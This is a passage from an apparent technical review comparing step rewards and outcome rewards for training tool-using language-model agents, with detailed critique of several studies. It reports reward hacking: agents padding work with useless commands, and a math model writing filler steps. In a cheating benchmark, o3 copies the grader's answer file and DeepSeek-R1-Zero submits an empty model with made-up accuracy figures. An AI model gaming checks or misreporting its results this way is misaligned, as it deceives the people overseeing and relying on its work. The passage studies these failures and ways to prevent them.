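Wang and colleagues repeated part of their training without the step penalties. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 30 steps on software repair and tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. The model solved 44.0% of the issues before training, 49.4% after training without the penalties and 56.0% after training with them.

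Without the penalties, the agent learned to print fixed text, reread files and run placeholder commands. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model. It also made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent with the full reward, which almost never repeated commands in this way. These extra calls filled the context and contributed little to the solutions.

This case is milder than the chemistry one, since the agent still solved more issues than it did before training. Wang and colleagues observed that useless commands increased and inferred that the agent was exploiting the judge, but they don't report how many stages the judge wrongly accepted in this run. Their explanation is plausible because the repeats increased under a reward that such commands could satisfy. A good check would be to count the repeats of an agent trained only on the outcome reward, since that agent has no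 stage judge to mislead.

They did train such an agent for comparison. On software repair, it improved for about 15 steps, then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. The agent trained with the full reward improved throughout the 30 steps and passed the other agent's best score in fewer than 10. On terminal tasks, it passed the other agent's best score within the first 30 of 80 steps.

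The full method also compares steps differently from the baseline and uses strong outside models to annotate the rollouts. No experiment removes just one of these: the stage reward, its limit, or the rule about which groups receive it. The results therefore support the combination, and the penalties are the only safeguard tested separately.

Wang and colleagues also had another language model check the judge's verdicts on 5,912 stages, and it found 4.84% of the verdicts wrong. That rate is low, but an average doesn't show whether a judge is safe to train against. If the errors favour a particular behaviour, such as rerunning tests, training will make that behaviour more common.

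### Learned judges of single steps

Research on mathematical reasoning provides an earlier and more extreme example. A process reward model is a language model that rates the correctness of each step in a solution, usually between 0 and 1. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these ratings to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO.

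The model learned to write many short, useless steps. On one question about a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (rated 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then others such as "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The later steps got low ratings, but any rating above zero increased the total reward, which reached 146.42. The model was less accurate than one trained on correct answers alone.

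Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first turns the ratings into penalties by subtracting a threshold $\eta$ and cutting off anything above zero:

$$r = \min(s - \eta,\; 0)$$

where $s$ is the rating. With a threshold of 0.9, "Solve" earns nothing and "ready" costs 0.78. The second remedy rewards the difference between the ratings of neighbouring steps. As with potential-based shaping, extra steps then can't raise the total without limit. Gao and colleagues report that both methods made training more stable. A designer could also score the whole solution by its worst step, which would make the "ready" and "nothing" steps harmful instead of profitable.

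Penalties alone have the opposite weakness, because a model can avoid them by writing less. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models exploited learned judges by adding correct but unnecessary steps or by writing very few steps, without getting more answers right. Tool-calling agents trained only to avoid loops also tended to stop early. Wang and colleagues combine their penalties with an outcome reward, which discourages stopping early in groups where some rollouts succeed.

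The survey also lists a coding method that rewards reasoning only if the program runs correctly. This condition is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues use, but when every attempt in a group fails, they all tie at zero.

### Observed gaming and feared gaming

An agent whose step reward rises while its task completions don't isn't necessarily gaming the reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to avoid the correct solution to one competition math problem. They then trained it on that problem with partial credit for five intermediate results, as judged by another language model. The average reward climbed to about 0.6, but the model never reached the correct final answer.

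Clay and colleagues interpret this as partial learning, because the model was finding real parts of the solution. An unmodified model did learn to solve the problem with the same reward. The chemistry agent also made real progress on the gold calls, but most of its calls were unnecessary and it no longer gave answers it could give before training. Telling these two cases apart requires reading some rollouts as well as comparing the reward with the completion rate.

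Evidence for the other kinds of gaming discussed so far is uneven. It is fairly clear for falling back on "safe" tools, which Kulkarni and colleagues observed in their agent. For tool-call hacking by search agents, it comes largely from one demonstration. The generic questions that *InfoPO* guards against are feared but have not been observed, and deliberate errors made to earn a recovery bonus have so far appeared only in a calculation.

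### Outcome rewards can be gamed too

Rewarding only the outcome doesn't remove the problem, because the outcome check may be flawed. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a careful solution and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on outcome rewards favours guessing an answer and then verifying it, since a guess, unlike giving up, can earn the reward. The paper doesn't claim to have shown that training causes this.

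In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often trained agents take such shortcuts. The benchmark gives an agent a command line and a Python interpreter for tasks such as analysing logs or speeding up a program. Every standard task has an honest solution, but the files also make cheating possible. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract records from a 50-megabyte log. It found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them, using two calls instead of about eight. Its output was correct, so an outcome reward would have given it full credit.

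In another case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which used exploits in 0.6% of runs. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training, but V3 learned its later skills mainly by imitation, while R1-Zero used reinforcement learning. Clay and colleagues describe systems of R1-Zero's type as being rewarded only for reaching the exact correct answer.

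This suggests but doesn't prove that training mainly on outcomes can leave a model more inclined to cheat. The two models differ in their whole later training, as Thaman acknowledges. The benchmark also tests models after training, so it doesn't show them learning to exploit a particular reward. And it includes no matched model trained with step rewards, so it can't show which type of reward leads to more gaming.

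Task difficulty matters here, as it does with step bonuses. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. A typical solution that didn't use them then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. The two Claude models' rates rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, but increases that small could be due to chance.

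Closing the shortcuts was the most effective remedy. Thaman hid the grader's files, protected the scoring scripts, checked intermediate steps and enforced stricter output formats. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Agents trained on step rewards need the same protection, because limits and gates that reward success more than failure work only if the check for success is sound.

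## Why can step rewards harm training when no one games them?

Step rewards can make an agent worse even when it isn't exploiting them, because the training algorithm can turn sensible-looking rewards into unhelpful updates. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee et al., 2026) reports such a case on the airline tasks of *τ-bench*. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's first step rewards scored 14 percentage points lower than the same model trained with a sparse reward. With recalibrated step rewards, it scored 1.5 points higher than the sparse-reward model. The paper attributes the gap to how step rewards combine with the outcome reward, but its experiments also changed other things that could explain it.

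### The first set of rewards

Modecrua and colleagues chose the first values by intuition. The table applies them to the two airline rollouts, using the earlier four-call reference and counting errors and duplicates before matches.

| Type of turn | Reward | A's calls | B's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a gold call | 1.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Right tool, some arguments right | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
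| Other read-only call (a lookup) | 0.3 | 0 | 9 |
| Other call that changes the database | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Message without a call | 0 | – | – |
| Error | −0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate call | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The step rewards add up to 3.7 for A and 5.7 for B, so B still has the higher total after A gets 1 for completing the task. The scheme therefore rewards padding, but Modecrua and colleagues don't report that their agents exploited it. In training, the agents with dense and sparse rewards both completed about 56% of their rollouts, and the gap between them appeared only in the later test.

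### How a useful lookup gets suppressed

The algorithm was MT-GRPO, the turn-level method from the two-turn trivia experiment. In a rollout of $K$ turns, the advantage of turn $k$ is

$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K} A^I_l + A^O$$

where $A^I_l$ compares the step reward at turn $l$ with the step rewards at the same position in the other rollouts, and $A^O$ is the outcome advantage.

Suppose two of four rollouts fail. Each failed rollout gets an outcome advantage of about −0.87 if the software divides by the sample standard deviation, or −1 if it divides by the population standard deviation, as used earlier. A lookup in a failed rollout has a turn advantage of about +0.05. Ignoring later turns, its total advantage is 0.05 − 0.87 = −0.82, so training makes the lookup less likely even though the designer rewarded it. Modecrua and colleagues call this advantage misalignment and found it for lookups and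 partly correct calls.

But this can't explain why the dense reward did worse than the sparse one. With only an outcome reward, the same lookup would get −0.87, slightly less than it gets with the dense reward. In the two successful rollouts, the lookup gets +0.92 with the dense reward and +0.87 with only the outcome reward. If lookups are equally common in successes and failures, the outcome terms cancel and only the small bonus remains.

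Step rewards can do more damage when training compares turns by their position across rollouts. In the trivia task, the first turn was always the search, but in a customer-service conversation, the fifth turn may be a lookup in three rollouts and a request for the customer's confirmation in the other. The lookups earn 0.3 each and the request earns 0, so their turn advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. Training then discourages the agent from asking for the explicit yes that the airline policy requires. As with the bonuses earlier, shrinking the lookup reward to 0.03 would leave these advantages unchanged.

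### Dead turns

A turn is dead when every rollout in the group has the same reward signal, so the advantage is zero and the turn doesn't affect the update. Modecrua and colleagues count 27.5% of turns as dead under the sparse reward and 11% under the dense one. They say the sparse reward's dead turns are routine lookups and messages, which leaves 86.4% of the remaining gradient on turns where some rollouts make the right call and others don't. Under the dense reward, 26.5% of the gradient goes to lookups and other state changes.

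It isn't clear how a pure outcome reward could produce this pattern. Under GRPO, every turn in a group is dead if the outcomes are all the same, and otherwise none is. The figures would make more sense if the sparse reward also scored gold calls turn by turn, but the paper labels it "outcome only".

Outcome rewards do concentrate learning on decisive turns, but through the averaging over many rollouts described earlier. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a state routine if every action the agent might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards. Looking up the customer before or after the reservation would be an example. Because the action makes no difference, each one gets the same advantage on average. If we call that average $m$, the expected update at the routine state is

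$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\, m = m\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The probabilities always add up to 1, so training can't raise all of them at once, and the pushes cancel. The only updates that survive on average come from turns where the choice affects the outcome.

An algorithm with accurate turn-level advantages also gives routine turns an advantage of exactly zero, so it avoids the noise they add in any single batch. Pernot and Retault show that its gain in signal-to-noise ratio grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the share of turns that matter. If extra routine turns make a rollout four times as long, the gain doubles. Their formula explained 99.9% of the variation in a small artificial environment built to satisfy its assumptions. The gain is smaller when estimates of each turn's value are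 imperfect.

A reward of 0.3 for lookups makes them earn a higher reward than messages even at turns where the choice between them had no effect on the outcome, so the updates from those turns no longer cancel out.

### Iterative Reward Calibration

The remedy that Modecrua and colleagues propose, Iterative Reward Calibration, sets the step rewards from recorded rollouts:

1. Collect rollouts and label each turn as a gold match, lookup, error and so on.
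2. For each type of turn $c$, compute the correlation $\rho_c$ between having at least one such turn in a rollout and completing the task. (This $\rho_c$ is unrelated to Pernot and Retault's $\rho$.)
3. Set the reward to $\alpha\rho_c$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, or to zero if the correlation is below a threshold.
4. Compute the final advantages, including the outcome term, and check that the average for each type has the sign the designer intended.
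5. Repeat until all the signs are right and the average step reward correlates well enough with success. This took two or three rounds.

They applied this to 5,952 rollouts from the dense run. The gap in the table is each type's frequency in successes minus its frequency in failures, in percentage points.

| Type of turn | First reward | Gap | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gold match | 1.0 | +67.1 | 1.0 |
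| Partial match | 0.5 to 0.99 | +8.4 | At least 0.5 |
| Other lookup | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Other state change | 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| Error | −0.1 | −76.0 | −0.1 |

The new values don't follow the formula. If they were proportional to these gaps and a gold match still earned 1, a partial match would earn about 0.13, a wrong state change would lose 0.02 and an error would lose 1.13. The gaps aren't exactly the correlations in step 3, but it seems unlikely that any version of the formula would give errors and wrong state changes the same penalty. In practice, the analysis removed one reward and changed the sign of another.

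Modecrua and colleagues also changed how they compute advantages. Their hybrid formula sums the current and later rewards, including the outcome, with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn. It normalises this total within the group, then adds 0.3 times the outcome advantage. In the failing rollout above, that last term is −0.26 instead of −0.87. On the recorded rollouts, the formula removed both sign errors and cut dead turns from 11% to 1.4%. Modecrua and colleagues present the drop in dead turns as an improvement, even though they credit dead turns for the success of the sparse reward.

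### The results, and what else changed

The test was the airline part of *τ²-Bench*, with 50 tasks and four trials of each. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended with the database in the correct state.

| Training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 63.8 |
| Sparse reward | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| First dense reward | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| Calibrated reward | 69.5 | 66.7 |

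Both models got worse with the first dense reward and did best with the calibrated one. But Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the larger model's 14-point gap to the learning rate, which controls the size of each update and was three times as high in the sparse run as in the dense run. They attribute another 25% to the concentration of gradient on useful turns, and only 5%, or 0.7 points, to misaligned advantages. These shares are estimates because no run changed the learning rate alone.

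A low learning rate could explain why the dense run didn't match the sparse run's 10-point improvement. It wouldn't explain why the dense run's agent ended up 4 points below the untrained model, but a drop of that size could be due to chance.

The runs also differed in length, with the sparse score taken at step 60 and the dense score at step 187. The smaller model's sparse run declined sharply after step 70, so a sparse agent tested at step 187 might have scored just as badly as the dense one.

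Another result for the larger model shows how much such settings can matter. When the only reward is for the outcome, every step reward is zero and the MT-GRPO formula reduces to ordinary GRPO. Yet with a sparse reward, ordinary GRPO scored 54.0% after 480 steps, while MT-GRPO scored 68.0% after 60. That is the same 14-point gap, with no dense reward in either run. Unless the "sparse" MT-GRPO run included some step rewards, the difference must come from the training settings or chance.

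The paper lists the settings of each run for the smaller model. The KL coefficient sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model.

| Reward | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 60 | 64.6 |
| First dense | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 116 | 57.3 |
| Calibrated | 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.2 | 180 | 59.1 to 66.7 |
| Calibrated | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 60 | 62.0 |
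| Calibrated, better argument matching, new prompt | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 430 | 68.0 |

The first and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because they have the same learning rate, KL coefficient and number of steps. In that comparison, the calibrated reward scored 2.6 points lower than the sparse one. The headline score of 66.7%, the highest in the table, comes from the last row, but that run trained seven times as long as the sparse run and used a different prompt.

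### How much could be chance?

If all 200 trials were independent, a score of 68% would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{200}} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

But four trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes a score look too precise. If the four trials always agreed, the sample would effectively contain only 50 observations, and the standard error would be 6.6 points.

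The larger model's sparse agent passed 68% of trials on average and passed all four trials on 44% of tasks. If every task were equally hard, we would expect it to pass all four on only 21% (0.68⁴), so difficulty clearly varies. Fitting a beta distribution, a common model for success rates that differ between tasks, to the 68% and 44% figures gives a standard error of about 5 points.

Two agents tested on the same tasks share some of this error. Miller therefore recommends comparing them task by task, but Modecrua and colleagues don't give results for each task. If the two agents' success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of just under 6 points and a 95% margin of about 11. The 14-point gap is larger than that margin, but the calibrated reward's leads over the sparse reward, 1.5 and 2.1 points, are far smaller than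 it.

Even for a claim about only these 50 tasks, the margin would be about 7 points. Neither margin includes the variation between agents trained with different random seeds. The simulated customers add more noise. *τ²-Bench* reports that the customer, played by GPT-4.1, made the task impossible in 13 of the 100 airline conversations checked. Modecrua and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 as the customer in their test.

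Some of the reported scores also don't fit the stated number of trials. With 200 trials, every score should be a multiple of 0.5%, but none of the smaller model's four main scores is. Perhaps some trials failed to run, or the scores are averages over several tests.

### Were the test tasks new?

Modecrua and colleagues trained on the original *τ-bench* airline tasks and describe the *τ²-Bench* tasks as a separate set. That separation is doubtful because *τ²-Bench* presents its airline domain as a verified version of the original, with clearer and corrected tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents with simulated users, also describes the new benchmark as the old airline and retail tasks plus 114 telecom tasks.

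The agents may therefore have practised many of the test tasks in an earlier form. The original airline set has 50 tasks. If training used all of them, 60 steps with 8 tasks each would cover the set almost 10 times, and 430 steps almost 70 times. Such practice would affect every trained agent, so it doesn't automatically favour one reward. But an agent rewarded for gold calls learns the reference solutions directly, which helps most when the same tasks reappear in the test.

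The original tasks also have errors. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. During training, an agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong key could lose both its step reward and its outcome reward.

### What a clean comparison would need

A clean test would start each run from the same model and change only the step rewards, keeping the algorithm, prompt, training tasks, simulated customer, KL coefficient and number of training steps the same. Because the best learning rate may depend on the reward, the researchers would try the same few learning rates with each reward, using several random seeds at each rate. They would choose when to stop using a separate set of tasks, not the final test.

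The test settings also need to stay fixed. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that *τ²-Bench* scores fell by 3 to 5 points when the software deleted all of the model's earlier reasoning instead of keeping the reasoning since the last customer message. That drop is larger than the calibrated reward's lead over the sparse reward.

The test would also have to be much larger. Under the assumptions above, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% reliability would take well over a thousand tasks with four trials each. Fifty tasks are enough to detect only large effects, such as a 14-point drop caused by the first dense reward when the learning rate is the same.

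Whether step rewards harm training may also depend on what scores the turns. Zhang describes TARL, in which a language model judges every turn, and reports that the method beat strong reinforcement-learning baselines on *τ-bench*.

### Does correlation measure a call's value?

A step reward should reflect how much a tool call changes the chance of success. A call's correlation with success can be a poor measure of this change.

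One reason is that necessary calls are often too common to correlate with success. In almost every airline rollout, successful or not, the agent looks up a reservation. The lookup's correlation with success is therefore near zero, even though the agent couldn't finish without it. A reward of zero is still reasonable for a model that already makes the lookup, because the outcome reward discourages it from stopping. But a model that hasn't learned to look anything up would lose useful help.

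The value for gold calls is high partly because a task counts as complete if the database matches the one those calls would produce. Rollouts with the gold changes therefore succeed almost by definition. The correlation confirms that the two checks agree, but it doesn't show which lookups or questions helped the agent choose the right change.

The mix of tasks also affects the result. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench* whose reference solution never changes the database, for example because the agent should refuse a request, so any change is a mistake. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original set. Penalizing database changes that are not in the reference solution suits such a test, but it could make an agent too hesitant in a business where most requests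 are legitimate and can be met in several ways.

Differences in task difficulty can even make a helpful step look harmful. Suppose an agent sometimes checks the fare rules before acting, mostly on hard tasks. The table shows invented results for 200 rollouts.

| Task | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 of 10 succeed (100%) | 81 of 90 succeed (90%) |
| Hard | 27 of 90 succeed (30%) | 2 of 10 succeed (20%) |
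| Both | 37 of 100 succeed (37%) | 83 of 100 succeed (83%) |

On each task, runs that include the check succeed 10 points more often, but across all tasks the check's correlation with success is −0.47. Iterative Reward Calibration would therefore penalise it. Task difficulty probably also explains why useful repeats were associated with failure in the loop experiments, and it may explain part of the 76-point gap associated with errors.

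Computing the correlation separately for each task would fix this example and match how GRPO compares rollouts. It wouldn't correct for differences between rollouts of the same task, such as a customer giving a confusing answer in only one of them. The branching method described earlier would avoid that problem by sampling several calls from the same point, but it takes many more rollouts. *TRACE* instead estimates credit turn by turn without training an extra model. Part of its reward telescopes, like potential-based shaping, so redundant calls can't accumulate credit through that part.

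## Do dense rewards speed learning or produce better agents?

Step rewards could make an agent learn faster, complete more tasks by the end of training, or call its tools more accurately, but one of these gains doesn't imply the others. A final score doesn't measure how fast an agent learned, because two agents can reach the same score after different amounts of training. To measure speed, researchers have to track the success rate during training and compare how many training steps each agent takes to reach the same rate.

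### What learning curves show

In work outside language models, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. The sparse reward was 100 for reaching the target and −1 for each step. The dense reward also depended on the direction and size of each move. Across five training runs, the agent learned faster with the dense reward but reached the same final performance with either one.

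*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) reports that turn-level rewards sped up training for language models. But final performance and stability depended heavily on the algorithm, so the rewards needed separate tuning for each algorithm. The early lead of *Lean4AgenticRL* on software repair fits this pattern, though its method changed more than the rewards.

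Learning the output format faster may do little to improve tool-calling accuracy. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) compares ways of combining a format reward with a score for correct calls. The median format reward reached 0.8 after 34 steps with GRPO and after 14 or 15 with the paper's own method. At step 60, however, that method's tool-calling accuracy was at most 50.9%, compared with 50.5% for the best baseline.

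Dense rewards can also produce early gains that don't last. *RSPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with dense rewards alone. The success rate rose and then fell, even as the dense reward kept increasing. The paper's method switches to an outcome reward for the final part of training.

### A controlled test on travel planning

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most carefully controlled comparison of final success. Its agents search for flights, hotels and other details, then write an itinerary that has to satisfy a budget, the user's preferences and common-sense rules. Each model first imitated about 1,200 successful rollouts, which averaged 9.2 tool calls, and then trained with GRPO, with only the reward varied.

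The sparse reward was 1 if the plan met every constraint. The dense reward gave partial credit for each constraint, with bonuses for satisfying whole categories. A third reward gave credit only for whole categories and full success. A curriculum started with partial credit and later switched to the sparse reward. All four score the finished plan, so this experiment tests partial credit rather than rewards for individual calls. The table shows success rates in percent on 1,000 test tasks.

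| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Whole categories | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Partial credit | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

The results only weakly support Wu and colleagues' conclusions that sparse rewards alone are suboptimal, that smaller models do best with the curriculum, and that the largest does best with partial credit. Partial credit changed success by −0.7, +0.4 and +1.9 points relative to the sparse reward. If we treat the test results as independent, the 95% margin for such a difference is about 4 points, before allowing for variation between training runs. No alternative reward changed success by more than that.

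Partial credit did improve parts of the plans. The 7-billion-parameter model satisfied all the common-sense rules in 87.4% of plans, compared with 78.3% under the sparse reward. But a plan can follow those rules and still exceed the budget.

Imitation had already made successes common enough for the agent to learn from the sparse reward. If every task were equally hard, about 56% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success at a success rate of 6.9%, compared with 17% at a rate of 19.7%.

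### Comparisons that favour dense rewards

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found a larger benefit, using five random seeds. The untrained agent scored 0.522 on average. Training with a binary reward lowered the score to 0.484, while a dense reward raised it to 0.563. Rounding the dense reward to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of its advantage over the binary one. The paper attributes the gain to breaking ties in groups where every rollout would fail under the binary reward, which doesn't require a precise score.

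Concentrating the dense reward on particular turns removed the benefit. The average fell to 0.510, and shuffling the reward among turns gave a similar 0.513, so choosing the right turns didn't seem to help. Turn-level credit did help a lot in the two-turn trivia task, perhaps because its turns were easier to compare across rollouts. Spreading the reward evenly did better with all five seeds, but the margin ranged from 0.003 to 0.134, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

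In an earlier comparison, *StepTool*, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each tool call succeeded, rate its contribution to the final answer from 0 to 5, and decide whether the agent had solved the task. They used these labels to train a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Across four test sets, the average success rate was 52.7% with step rewards and 44.2% with only the final reward. With step rewards, the agent also used more of the relevant tools (82% compared with 75%).

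However, the final-reward agent did no better than one trained only by imitation, which averaged 44.6%. Its training also treated the whole task as a single step, while *StepTool* optimised every step. A better test used *StepTool*'s optimisation with the intermediate rewards set to zero. That agent also did clearly worse than the full method, which is good evidence that the step rewards helped. But GPT-4 labelled the training data and graded the test results, so the agent may partly have learned to satisfy GPT-4.

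### Process against outcome rewards in search

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, compute a process reward for each intermediate step by continuing from it several times and checking the final answers:

$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of continuations, $v_i$ is the correctness of the answer in continuation $i$, $n_i$ is the number of steps in that rollout, and $\alpha$ reduces the value of long rollouts. If four continuations from a search each produce a three-step rollout and three of them answer correctly, then with $\alpha = 0.9$ the search scores 0.75 × 0.9³, or about 0.55. A search that runs but never leads to a correct answer scores zero.

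GPT-4o generated the steps, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then learned from about 13,000 pairs of better and worse steps through DPO, which DeLoop also uses. The table shows average exact-match accuracy over five question sets.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0 |
| Imitation of the better steps | 23.9 |
| Outcome reward, 5,000 questions | 21.3 |
| Outcome reward, 10,000 questions | 32.0 |
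| Process reward, 5,000 questions | 34.5 |

When trained on the same number of questions, the agent given the process reward scored 13.2 points higher than the agent given the outcome reward. Doubling the number of questions for the outcome reward closed most of that gap, so the evidence that process rewards help agents learn from less data is stronger than the evidence that they produce better final agents.

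Zhang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against GPU hours. The process-trained agent improved faster on questions that need several searches, but both agents improved at similar rates on simpler questions. The comparison covers only training on four GPUs, not the computation GPT-4o used to generate the steps. The process-trained agent also learned from a stronger model's choices and used a different algorithm, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of the reward.

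*Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) found a similar pattern when it removed turn-level rewards from a system of cooperating search agents. Performance fell by 3.9 points on questions that need one search and by 15.2 on those that need several. The paper's turn-level reward is the change in the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, so it measures progress towards the outcome more directly than a bonus for running a search.

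### Better calls without better agents

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis*, train agents on travel-booking tasks with a two-part reward:

$$R = 0.5R_{\text{call}} + 0.5R_{\text{sequence}}$$

$R_{\text{call}}$ is the average score of the agent's calls. Half of each score depends on whether the call runs, and half on how well its name, argument structure and values match the reference. $R_{\text{sequence}}$ is the share of reference calls that the agent makes after the calls they depend on. It matches calls by tool name alone.

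The experiment on each part used the same 100 questions for training and testing. Turn accuracy is the share of turns the agent completed before its first failed turn. Call accuracy is the share of reference calls it matched exactly. Both are percentages for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Reward | Turn accuracy | Call accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5 | – |
| Call score only | 32.2 | 15.3 |
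| Sequence score only | 37.5 | 37.6 |
| Both | 52.1 | 49.5 |

The reward for good calls produced the lowest call accuracy. This may be because the score is an average over the calls made, so an agent can earn full marks by making one correct call and stopping. In the flight change, looking up the customer and then giving up earns 1 for the call score but only 0.25 for the sequence score. The sequence score, however, still counts calls with the wrong arguments. Under the sequence reward, about 90% of calls ran but only 52% matched the reference.

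Cheng and colleagues describe both parts as essential, and these results support that. But they did not train with a binary reward, so the experiment doesn't show that graduated rewards beat an outcome reward. The gains on new questions were also smaller. The Qwen3 model improved from 34.4% to 36.4% in the best of four runs that used only reinforcement learning, and got worse in the other three. A weaker 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 13.4% to between 21.3% and 25.8%.

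A tool bonus can also make an agent use tools more often without making it more capable. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) studies a computer-use agent that can work through the screen or call tools directly. With a dense tool bonus, tool adoption on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not change.

Between 98% and 100% of the agent's tool calls ran, but none of its 23 pattern-based find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions achieved the intended result. The server reported success even when a pattern matched nothing, so its response gave the agent no reason to correct itself. Adding tool documentation to the prompt increased tool use without improving accuracy.

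An agent can keep calling tools often after the reward for doing so is removed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent first with tool rewards and then without them. The agent still made three to five calls per question in the second stage, while an agent trained only for accuracy made about one. Rewarding every tool call in the first stage led to many redundant calls, whereas rewarding tool use only in connection with the answer led the agent to use tools sparingly.

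### Agents trained without step rewards

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the web navigation agents in *WebAgent-R1* with only a binary outcome reward, and they mention rewards for intermediate steps as a possible extension. The paper does not compare sparse and dense rewards, although Modecrua and colleagues write that it found sparse ones better for web navigation. It does show that a binary reward can work well after imitation. The success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 8.5% to 20.6% through imitation, then to 44.8% through reinforcement learning.

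*MUA-RL* chose a binary reward, arguing that complex rewards can discourage trial and error. A reward for completing the task also accepts any valid route and gives the agent nothing for correct syntax alone. The researchers dropped a requirement to tell the customer certain facts because it interfered with learning to use the tools. After imitation training, their 32-billion-parameter agent improved from 31.1% to 45.4% on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. They never trained a version with step rewards, so their reasons for choosing a binary reward remain untested.

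Their agents also learned to make fewer calls to a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts, and a tool for handing the customer to a human, even though no penalty discouraged these calls. An outcome reward alone can therefore reduce some unnecessary calls.

The Laguna report describes error penalties and *Each Prompt Matters* describes partial credit, so some model developers use step rewards beyond small experiments. To measure the benefit of these rewards, a developer would need to publish an otherwise identical run without them.

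### The comparisons side by side

The table collects the main comparisons, including those from earlier sections. The first nine rows compare a sparser reward with a denser one, and the rest compare two dense designs or a trained agent with an untrained one. "Success" figures are percentages unless marked otherwise, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Study | Model and task | Change in reward | Held fixed | Success | Calls |
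|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, travel planning | Success only → partial credit | Starting model, data, settings | 60.9 → 62.8 | – |
| *Coverage, Not Targeting* | Multi-turn agent | Binary → dense | Training conditions | Score 0.484 → 0.563 | – |
| *StepTool*, Yu and colleagues | 7B Llama-based model, online tools | Final reward → step rewards | Labels, main settings | 44.2 → 52.7 | Relevant tools used: 75% → 82% |
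| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, search questions | Outcome → process | Starting model, questions | 21.3 → 34.5 | – |
| *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* | Search agents, multi-step questions | Turn rewards added | Rest of the method | +15.2 points | – |
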